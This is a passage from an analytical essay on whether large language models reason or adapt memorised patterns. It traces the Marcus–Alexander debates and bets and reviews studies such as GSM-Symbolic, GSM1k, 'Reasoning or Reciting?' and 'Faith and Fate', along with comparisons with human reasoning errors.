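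Under the broad definition, a network that teaches itself to manipulate symbols counts as a hybrid. Any network that reasons well may then count as evidence that AI needs hybrids, and engineers can no longer use that claim to decide what to build. Marcus accepts something close to this when he treats the *Noema* essay as a "monumental concession" by LeCun. They still disagreed about how much structure designers would have to supply. Marcus wanted designers to supply a good deal, partly because infants had seemed to learn rules in experiments, though much larger studies have since failed to confirm that result.

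In the same reply, he discussed Minerva, which had scored 50 per cent on the MATH benchmark that summer. He pointed out that it still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers and concluded that it had not mastered "reasoning and abstraction". He was right about the multiplication, but that does not settle whether Minerva reasoned or matched patterns. It got just over 80 per cent of ten-digit additions right, which implies an error in roughly 2 per cent of digits if the errors were independent. Long multiplication of two four-digit numbers takes about 32 steps, counting both products and additions, so a system with a sound method and the same error rate per step would get only about half of the answers right.

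### Retesting GPT-3's old mistakes

In June 2022, Marcus also had a long exchange with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had noticed that Marcus would publish a list of things a model could not do, and that a larger model would do most of them a year or two later. In *My Bet* (2022), he gave the newest version of GPT-3 questions that older models had failed.

| Questions | Model that had failed them | Newer GPT-3, by Alexander's count |
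|---|---|---|
| Nine that Marcus published in January 2020 | GPT-2 | Between 5 and 7 right |
| Six from Marcus and Davis's article of August 2020 | The original GPT-3 | 4.5 right |

GPT-2 had given a total of five when the prompt described someone putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, while the newer model gave three. Alexander also tried a question similar to each of Marcus's published examples, to check that OpenAI had not simply trained the model on them.

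Alexander thought the questions caused some of the remaining mistakes. In one prompt, the speaker grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and GPT-3 had to fill in which language they spoke fluently. It answered "Spanish", but Marcus wanted "English". Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess at how the sentence would continue. When Alexander asked instead for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered "English".

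Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change" because he thought the models still had no internal picture of how the world works. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only questions that the older models got wrong, and so could not have noticed if the new one had got worse at others.

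Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, with chance determining which ones. The first model fails 40 questions. Given only those 40, the second model should get 24 right, which looks like a large improvement. But it should also fail 24 of the 60 questions that the first model got right, and nobody sees those failures because those questions aren't asked again.

When Davis ran the whole set from the 2020 article on the newer GPT-3, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some new mistakes. Alexander's test therefore exaggerated the improvement, though it is still good evidence for his narrower claim that particular mistakes tend not to last. The objection doesn't apply to the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, because Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues scored old and new methods on the same sets of problems, regardless of which ones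 the model had failed before.

### Does logic grow out of pattern matching?

Alexander also questioned what the mistakes could prove. GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 over a hundred billion. The human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, by an estimate that he himself called irresponsible. GPT-3, at about a thousandth of that size, reasoned poorly but better than GPT-2, and he saw no reason to conclude from this that a larger network would fail.

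Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, against 63 per cent for GPT-3. These percentages fit scores of 11 and 9.5 on the fifteen questions in his two rounds. Five-year-olds have all the parts of a human brain, so Alexander asked whether this child had a model of the world. He answered that people start by predicting patterns, not with an ability to do logic. In his view, they build more abstract patterns on top of simpler ones, and may eventually reach something that looks like formal logic if they are old enough, are paying attention and grow up in a culture that practises it.

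He cited as evidence the work of the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who had put simple syllogisms to peasants in Uzbekistan. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. He added that he would believe an old man who had been there and seen a white one.

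This example supports Alexander's case less than he supposed. The man consistently applied a principle about when to trust what people say, so he was reasoning about the question even though he declined to reason from its premises. Luria's interviews suggest that school teaches people to accept premises for the sake of argument, but they do not show that people who haven't been to school cannot draw inferences.

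In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus replied that human weaknesses were the wrong standard. People are bad at arithmetic, but building a machine that is also bad at it would not amount to building a general intelligence. He also denied ever having claimed proof. Companies had given scaling a very expensive trial, and he regarded its failures as evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. That is reasonable, but the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came out of the same trial and has to count as evidence too. Alexander gave his theory of the brain a close to even chance of being right.

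### The dead cow

In a postscript, Marcus and Davis discussed "Let's think step by step", the sentence that Kojima and colleagues had made famous two weeks earlier. Marcus suspected that its effect would depend on the kind of problem, and he asked Davis to look into it. By Marcus's account, Davis found a failure on his first try. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. GPT-3's answer was that burying the cow takes a few hours and a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

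Others read the same gains as a sign that the ability had been in the model all along. In the 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern stated the principle behind this reading: "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model may give a bad answer only because someone asked badly. Gwern thought people were still using the models in "extremely dumb ways" and counted written reasoning among the techniques that had brought striking gains.

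A year earlier, another pseudonymous writer had explained why prompts might hide what a model can do. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) argued that a mouse runs a maze to get the food at the end, but a language model has no such reason to do its best. It has learned to continue text by people who know a lot and people who know little, so part of its task is to make the mistakes a given writer would make. On most tests in OpenAI's own paper, GPT-3 did about as well when prompted as a network one five-hundredth its size did after further training on the task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than it did when prompted, or its size had added very little.

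Davis's cow example shows that adding the sentence to the prompt does not make GPT-3 reliable, and that the steps it writes can be fluent but absurd. Kojima and colleagues had already found that the sentence slightly lowered accuracy on common-sense questions, so Marcus was right that the kind of problem matters. One failure is also some evidence about how often the model fails. Davis had a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure on his first try if GPT-3 got 90 per cent of such questions right, and a 70 per cent chance if it got only 30 per cent right. His result therefore favours the 30 per cent figure by seven to one, provided that he picked the question at random.

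But he and Marcus had used the question before, so this test has the same kind of flaw that Davis found in Alexander's, working in the opposite direction. The question also assumes that the cow will live again, and a model trained to continue text tends to produce answers that fit the text's assumptions. To show that GPT-3 had no idea that death is permanent, Davis would have had to ask about it in several ways, some without the false assumption, and repeat each question many times.

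The rise in average scores supports the opposite reading more strongly, but only up to a point. Adding the sentence does not change the network's weights, and the sentence contains no information about arithmetic, so whatever raised GPT-3's scores must already have been in the network. But this was an ability to write down useful steps and then use them, which doesn't show that the network could have solved the same problems without writing.

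An average also hides which problems improved. A gain of 10 points may combine a gain of 30 on some problems with a loss of 20 on others. nost adds that a larger model may score higher because it is better at guessing what the questioner wants, even if it is no better at the task. This is a useful warning, but nost also expected larger models to stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and expected little to come of it. The models' mathematical results in 2026 count against that forecast, although the models that produced them differ from GPT-3 in more than size.

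Gwern's principle also needs a limit. If every failure can be blamed on the prompt, no result could count against a claim that a model has some ability. Likewise, no success could count as evidence of an ability if critics can always reply that the company may have put the question in the training data, as Marcus suggested about GPT-3. Either claim is testable only if someone says in advance which prompts and which new questions would count.

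### BIG-bench

In the same week of June 2022, 442 researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, with results for models of many sizes. Larger models did better on many tasks but not all. Marcus called the exceptions "the wall" and quoted the researchers' conclusion that some problems "will require new approaches, rather than scale alone".

This supports Marcus on scale, but it is not an argument for symbolic components in particular. The limitations the researchers had in mind included models' inability to handle very long texts or to do more computation before producing the next token, which they would need to do arithmetic on arbitrarily long numbers. Written reasoning is a new way to address the second limitation, and it needs no logic engine. In October 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Google tried it on 23 BIG-bench tasks in which earlier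 models had not beaten the average human rater. With chain-of-thought prompts, Codex beat the average rater on 17 of them.

### The odds each side gave

By then, Marcus and Alexander were putting numbers on their disagreement. Marcus first offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander refused because he expected the same thing. He offered predictions of his own instead, three of which concern the first system that most people would accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range and flexibility of a human mind:

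- It will descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 (90 per cent).
- It will do so without people deliberately adding neurosymbolic parts of the kind Marcus recommends (66 per cent).
- It will need no further paradigm shift at all, apart from additions such as sensors and a longer memory for text (40 per cent).

Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90 per cent, against Alexander's 60, and the chance that it needs symbol manipulation at 80 per cent, against Alexander's 34. Marcus calculated Alexander's figures by subtracting Alexander's own predictions from 100. The 34 may be slightly too high, because the 66 per cent it was subtracted from covered only AGI that descends from deep learning without added symbolic parts. Alexander's predictions leave 24 per cent for a descendant of deep learning with such parts, and 10 per cent for something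 else, which might or might not use symbols. His probability for symbols was therefore between 24 and 34 per cent, still far below Marcus's 80. Marcus accepted both the bet about neurosymbolic parts and the one about a paradigm shift.

The table gives these bets and several related ones as they stand in December 2026.

| Bet or offer | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander and a reader called Vitor, June 2022 | $100 on whether an image generator could follow three of five complicated prompts by June 2025 | Alexander won |
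| Marcus's offer to Elon Musk, 2022 | $100,000, later $500,000, on whether AI would pass three of five tests in 2029 | Musk had not replied a week later |
| Marcus and Alexander, June 2022 | Whether AGI will include deliberately added neurosymbolic parts | Open |
| Marcus and Alexander, June 2022 | Whether AGI will need a paradigm shift | Open |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage, December 2024 | $2,000 against $20,000 on whether AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

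### The bet about pictures

Alexander and Vitor's bet came from DALL-E 2's trouble with sentences such as the one about the beagle. Vitor thought fixing it would take a real model of the world, while Alexander expected slightly better models to be enough. They agreed on five prompts, including one for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The generator would have ten tries at each prompt and had to get every detail right at least once for three of the five.

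Alexander recounts what followed in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). DALL-E 2 got none of the five prompts right. Three months later, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet, but he withdrew the claim after professional image raters judged only one prompt correct. DALL-E 3 got two right in January 2024. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first try, and Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled for Alexander.

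In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but disputed the conclusion. He argued that a company could have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years, and that success on five sentences does not show a general ability to combine parts. He asked the same model for a row of five characters, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had found one himself, with a prompt about a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. The generators had clearly improved at combining parts, since they now followed sentences they had failed on in 2022, but they still failed when a prompt had enough parts.

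### From Musk to Brundage

Musk had said, roughly, that he would be surprised if AGI did not arrive by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus proposed five things that AI would still be unable to do that year: explain what is going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a program can check. Musk would win the bet if AI managed three. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, and others then added money, and on 3 June Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) announced the higher stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

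The later bet with Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, sets a higher standard for AI. Marcus and Brundage kept the film, novel, code and proof tasks and dropped the cooking one. The new tasks include writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries, all with little or no human help. AI may fail only two of the ten tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three. Brundage also stands to lose ten times what he can gain, so the odds he accepted make sense only if he was at least 91 per cent sure of winning.

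A panel of judges will decide, and the phrase "little or no human help" may matter. When Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* But he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and for that reason denied that it meant AGI had arrived.

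### What would settle the bets about symbols?

The two bets between Marcus and Alexander cannot be settled until most people agree that AGI exists. Even then, they may disagree about who won. In 2022, Marcus said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system that could read and write symbolic statements in a memory. Today's models often keep notes in files and run programs, which comes close to this description. Alexander could reply that these are only the extra equipment his prediction allowed for.

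In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. It scored 99 per cent when the software connecting it to the games was adapted to it. While playing, it wrote a compact description of each game, with details such as the current level and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product makes and manipulates symbolic models of the world, but added that nobody knew how robust this ability was.

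Astra vindicates Marcus's view that symbols are useful for reasoning, and under his 2022 definition it may well be a learned hybrid. But Alexander's bet is about parts that people deliberately add. If Astra learned to write these descriptions in training, it is evidence for Alexander, and for Browning and LeCun, who had said a network could learn to do this. It also changes how to interpret the 2022 experiments, since a written chain of thought is a small version of what Marcus welcomed in Astra.

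Marcus could answer with a distinction from his Nautilus essay, between having symbols and processing them by rules that work for any value. A model might write symbols but still process them by their rough similarity to what it has seen. Finding out requires knowing how the system works, and companies now publish much less about this than Google did in 2022. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026 without explaining whether the proof assistant Lean only checked the finished proofs or also helped the model find them. If Lean helped find them, people had given the network a symbolic tool, and the results would support Marcus's side better than his opponents'.

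## Are correct answers adapted from similar training examples?

A model that applies rules and one that adapts similar examples may give the same answer to a familiar question. To tell them apart, researchers change details such as names or numbers but keep the reasoning the question requires. A model that applies rules should do about equally well on both versions, while one that adapts similar examples should do worse on the new version because fewer of its training examples resemble it.

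Accuracy can also fall because the new version is harder or less clear than the old one, and small differences may be due to chance. Stable scores don't rule out pattern matching, since a model may be matching a pattern abstract enough to cover both versions.

### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text. They used three small models from EleutherAI, a research group that had published the models' training text. They counted how often each number occurs in that text and had the models multiply it by numbers from 1 to 50. They then subtracted accuracy on the rarest tenth of the numbers from accuracy on the most common tenth.

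The largest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36 per cent of the multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher with common numbers than with rare ones. On addition problems, it got 88 per cent right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the training text.

Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply by any method, and Razeghi and colleagues accept that factors other than frequency may explain part of the gap. But 23 and 24 are almost the same size, and GPT-J scored over 20 points higher on 24, which is more common. The gap disappeared when GPT-J learned from sixteen examples to convert decades to years perfectly, a task that only requires adding a zero. So GPT-J seems to have had a general method for this conversion but to have depended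 on familiar cases for multiplication.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for similar effects in GPT-4. One task was to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. They also compared common and rare versions of the same task. GPT-4 correctly calculated (9/5)x + 32, the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, about a third of the time. It almost never got (7/5)x + 31 right, although that formula takes the same steps.

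McCoy and colleagues think it remarkable that GPT-4, a system trained to predict words, can decode a cipher at all. In 2024, they repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. This training weakened the effect but did not remove it. o1 did much better on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, but its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

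### Familiar tasks with different rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the conventions of eleven tasks. In base 9, for example, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. They tested GPT-4 and three other models. The table shows some of GPT-4's results, in per cent correct, when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual convention | Altered convention |
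|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10: 98 | Base 9: 39 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at 0: 74 | Lists start at 1: 25 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Normal board: 88 | Knights and bishops swapped: 54 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Mostly true premises: 99 | Premises that contradict common sense: 83 |

GPT-4 scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing on the chess task, so it had almost no ability to judge openings on the altered board. But it generally understood the new conventions. When Wu and colleagues asked which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90 per cent of the time. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11.

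GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39 to 67 per cent with two worked examples, and to 88 per cent with sixteen. Its failures without examples are therefore weaker evidence against a general method than they would be if it had kept failing with them. Chain-of-thought prompting similarly revealed abilities that models seldom used without help. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did well under the usual conventions tended to do better under the altered ones. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together, in different proportions.

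They didn't test people, but they expected that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conventions if they had to answer quickly, and could succeed with enough time. This is plausible for base 9, where people can check each carry on paper, and less so for chess, where players rely heavily on familiar positions. Direct retests of current models on these tasks are hard to find, so the figures mainly describe models from early 2023. But GPT-4 got all 1,000 two-digit sums in base 10 right without writing steps, so it had no gap like the one Razeghi and colleagues had found in GPT-J's additions.

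### Pieces of a multiplication

Nouha Dziri and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), asked whether models solve long problems by joining fragments that they have seen before. They drew each calculation as a graph. For 7 × 49, the graph contains these steps:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28.
3. 28 + 6 = 34, so the answer is 343.

Every intermediate result is a point in the graph, with arrows from the results it depends on. Dziri and colleagues could therefore compare the part of the graph leading to each result with the calculations in the training data. They found that these parts appeared in full in the training data much more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong.

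GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time. After further training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed almost completely on larger ones.

Joining familiar fragments can be part of reasoning. Someone doing long multiplication recalls products such as 7 × 9 from memory and combines them. Their method works for numbers of any length, whereas GPT-3's failure on larger numbers suggests that it had not learned such a general method.

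Later results show that the failure Dziri and colleagues found depends on training and is not a fixed limit of networks of this kind. In 2024, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on multiplications with all the steps written out, then gradually removed the steps. The network, which has about a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, learned to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy without writing anything before the answer. Deng also tested o1 and found that it multiplied numbers of up to about nine digits fairly well, whereas GPT-4o struggled beyond four.

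### Fresh questions for an old test

Altered questions can also reveal test contamination, which means that a model's training text included test questions or close copies of them. GSM8K, the set of school word problems used in the chain-of-thought experiments, had been public since 2021. By 2024, nobody outside the AI companies could tell how much of a high score was due to contamination.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. The problems match those in the older GSM8k set in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4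 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a high probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger gaps between their two scores, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the text.

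But the gaps were small compared with the models' scores on the new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Recall of stored answers cannot explain those correct solutions, although a more abstract kind of pattern matching could.

Contamination may also matter less in stronger models. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have removed test questions from only that model's training text. Zhang and colleagues think Mistral Large had learned enough elementary reasoning to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones.

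### The small kiwis

In Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), the best-known study of this kind, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions.

In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If Friday's number is a and Saturday's is b, the answer is a + b + 2a, so for 31 and 46 it would be 139. A second test, GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant remark, in this item that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Oliver still has 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

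Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some questions longer. One original question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, which comes to $31. The longer version lowers the rate to 30 cents after 25 minutes and takes a quarter off any bill above $10, so the answer is $18. The table shows the percentage of questions that five models answered correctly.

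| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this, especially in the stronger models. The extra conditions make a question longer, so a model with a sound but error-prone method would also do worse. The irrelevant remarks caused the most surprising failures.

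### Are the drops larger than chance?

In 2025, Desi Ivanova and colleagues criticised the study's statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published by ICLR Blogposts. With only 100 original questions, a model with an 85 per cent chance of answering each one correctly would usually score from about 78 to 92. Phi-3-mini's score dropped from 85.0 to 80.7, which is well within that range.

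Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that chance should play little part, because someone who has understood a question should answer it correctly every time, whatever the names in it. Gemma 2 sometimes answered a question correctly but failed it when they changed only the names. This is good evidence that it did not apply an error-free rule, but it doesn't rule out a general method that sometimes goes wrong, which would produce the same variation.

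*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change with the new names and numbers. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

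The remaining failures had different causes in different models. A small version of Gemma stopped doing worse on the new questions when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which thing. Phi-2 stopped doing worse when it wrote a program and left the arithmetic to Python. Learned patterns remained the researchers' best explanation for only two models.

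A test with 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the effect is zero. In the original study, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new questions. But all the models received the same questions, with the same larger numbers, so these drops are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion weights, so their results don't apply directly to today's leading systems.

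### Are the irrelevant remarks irrelevant?

GPT-4o's score fell from 95 to 63 per cent, too large a drop to be explained by chance. The added remarks may have seemed relevant, because people usually mention something when it matters. A reader who learns that five kiwis were small may suspect that Oliver should not count them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an article on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so the article used 945 new questions, with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6.

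GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on the full set, as the models in Apple's study had. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer, and classified only 117 of them as clearly irrelevant. One of these mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, when the customer was buying fewer. GPT-5.5 did not classify as clearly irrelevant a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had later counted for two points instead of three. On the 117 remaining questions, the models' scores fell by at most 2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

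Apple's tests included GPT-4o, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why its drop disappeared. That suggests that unclear questions caused much of the drop. But the filter may have favoured the models, since GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and may have labelled a remark ambiguous because it would mislead a language model. GPT-5.5 rejected almost nine tenths of the questions. A second filter, which used Claude Opus 4.6, rejected about two thirds, and the drops were still negligible. Human judges would provide a better check.

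Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two of them eight worked examples in which the correct solution left out a remark of this kind. Llama 3 did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. If the models had failed only because it was unclear whether such remarks mattered, the examples should have helped.

Schoolchildren make a similar mistake. Around 1980, French researchers asked 97 primary-school pupils how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. Most combined the numbers and gave an age. These children could reason about many things, but they had learned that solving a school problem means using all the numbers in it.

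### Tracing answers to their sources

Altered questions test the effect of training indirectly. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues instead looked for the training documents that contributed to particular answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million training documents.

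They used influence functions, a method that estimates how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model without each document would measure influence more directly, but it would take far too much computation. They applied the method to factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, and ranked the documents by their influence on each answer.

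The researchers looked for each question's answer in the 500 documents that most influenced the model's response. With the smaller model, they found it for more than half of the factual questions but fewer than a tenth of the mathematical ones. The documents for the mathematical questions usually lacked the intermediate results too, but they often explained a method, for example by working through a formula or giving computer code that calculates a slope.

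The same documents also tended to influence the models' answers to many questions of the same mathematical type, even when the numbers differed, while answers to different factual questions were influenced by mostly different documents. We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from many demonstrations and applied it to new numbers. It is hard to reconcile with the models retrieving a solved problem and adjusting the answer.

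The evidence is limited, partly because influence functions are approximations. The 5 million documents were also a small part of the training data, so a document with the exact answer to a mathematical question may have been outside the sample. But the same sampling limit applied to the factual questions, and their answers did turn up. The mathematical questions were also easy, and harder ones might depend on the training data differently. In Hahn and Chater's scheme, the results suggest that the models use something more abstract than similarity to individual cases, but don't show whether they apply it strictly, as a rule requires.

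### Do people make the same mistakes?

People reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same. In a test that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked to turn over only the cards that could break the rule. These are A and 7, but only about one person in ten chooses them. When the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over a certain age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is too young.

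Beliefs affect judgement in a similar way. If all whales can swim and some animals that can swim are enormous, it doesn't follow that some whales are enormous, even though that conclusion is true. In 1983, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models show much the same pattern. Saparov and He had already found a related effect in GPT-3, which planned its proofs better when the premises matched real life.

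Studdiford and Lupyan compared 142 people with 46 language models on questions about everyday situations. In one, coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. The coffee should get colder, and 79 per cent of people said so. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1 per cent said it would get colder, although the stew was also on the table. The models made similar errors. One version of Gemma tended to get the same kinds of question wrong as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories. People who got a question wrong often got it wrong again when they saw it a second time, so momentary inattention doesn't explain their errors.

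### Riddles without a trick

People and models don't always make the same mistakes. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The table shows how often nine language models and 100 people gave an acceptable answer.

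| | Models (per cent) | People (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original riddles | 84.9 | 50.5 |
| Riddles without the trick | 50.7 | 80.5 |

The models looked for a trick in about half of the altered riddles, while people did so in about an eighth. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse.

Fascendini and colleagues then gave the models the first 40 per cent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. Some models reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. The worse performance on altered versions of memorised riddles is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that models adapt answers from similar training examples.

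The comparison with people is less fair. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the human scores on the originals are weak evidence of how people behave when they remember an answer. People could also take as long as they liked, whereas the models had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation without extended reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same models would notice the missing trick if they had time to work through the question. Finally, asking how something ordinary is possible encourages the reader to look for a catch.

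### Does it matter that people share the errors?

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if sensitivity to content showed that a system does not really reason, it would show the same about people. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single failure, such as the one involving the small kiwis, as proof that a model cannot reason.

However, the reply doesn't show that the models reason. Both people and models may be matching patterns when they make these errors, and Studdiford and Lupyan favour that view of everyday reasoning. Models may also have learned these errors from human writing without sharing the process that causes them in people.

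The reply also applies only to errors that people and models have in common. People who can work out (9/5)x + 32 with pencil and paper can work out (7/5)x + 31 the same way, so GPT-4's failure on the second formula has no obvious human counterpart. Nor does the failure of a model that does long multiplication well on numbers of one size but gets almost every answer wrong when they are a digit or two longer. These failures are better evidence than the shared errors that a model lacks a general method, at least for the task in question.

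Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people can also reconsider a first answer and see that it is wrong. Someone who has just said that the stew gets warmer will probably agree, on reflection, that a stove does not heat a table across the room. The strongest models in their study made fewer of these errors to begin with. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87, against 71 for people, but some weaker models gave answers that were more like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the strongest models have learned better patterns, not more abstract ones, but they could not examine the models' internal workings to find out.

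## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model can write a sound derivation and give the right answer, yet have reached that answer some other way. Reading the derivation doesn't show whether this happened. Theorists have therefore asked what written steps could add to a network's abilities, and experimenters have altered or removed the steps to see whether the answer changes.

### What a single pass can compute

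A transformer has a fixed number of layers and makes one pass through them to produce each new token. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, so a longer question allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Written intermediate results serve as working memory because the next pass can start from them.

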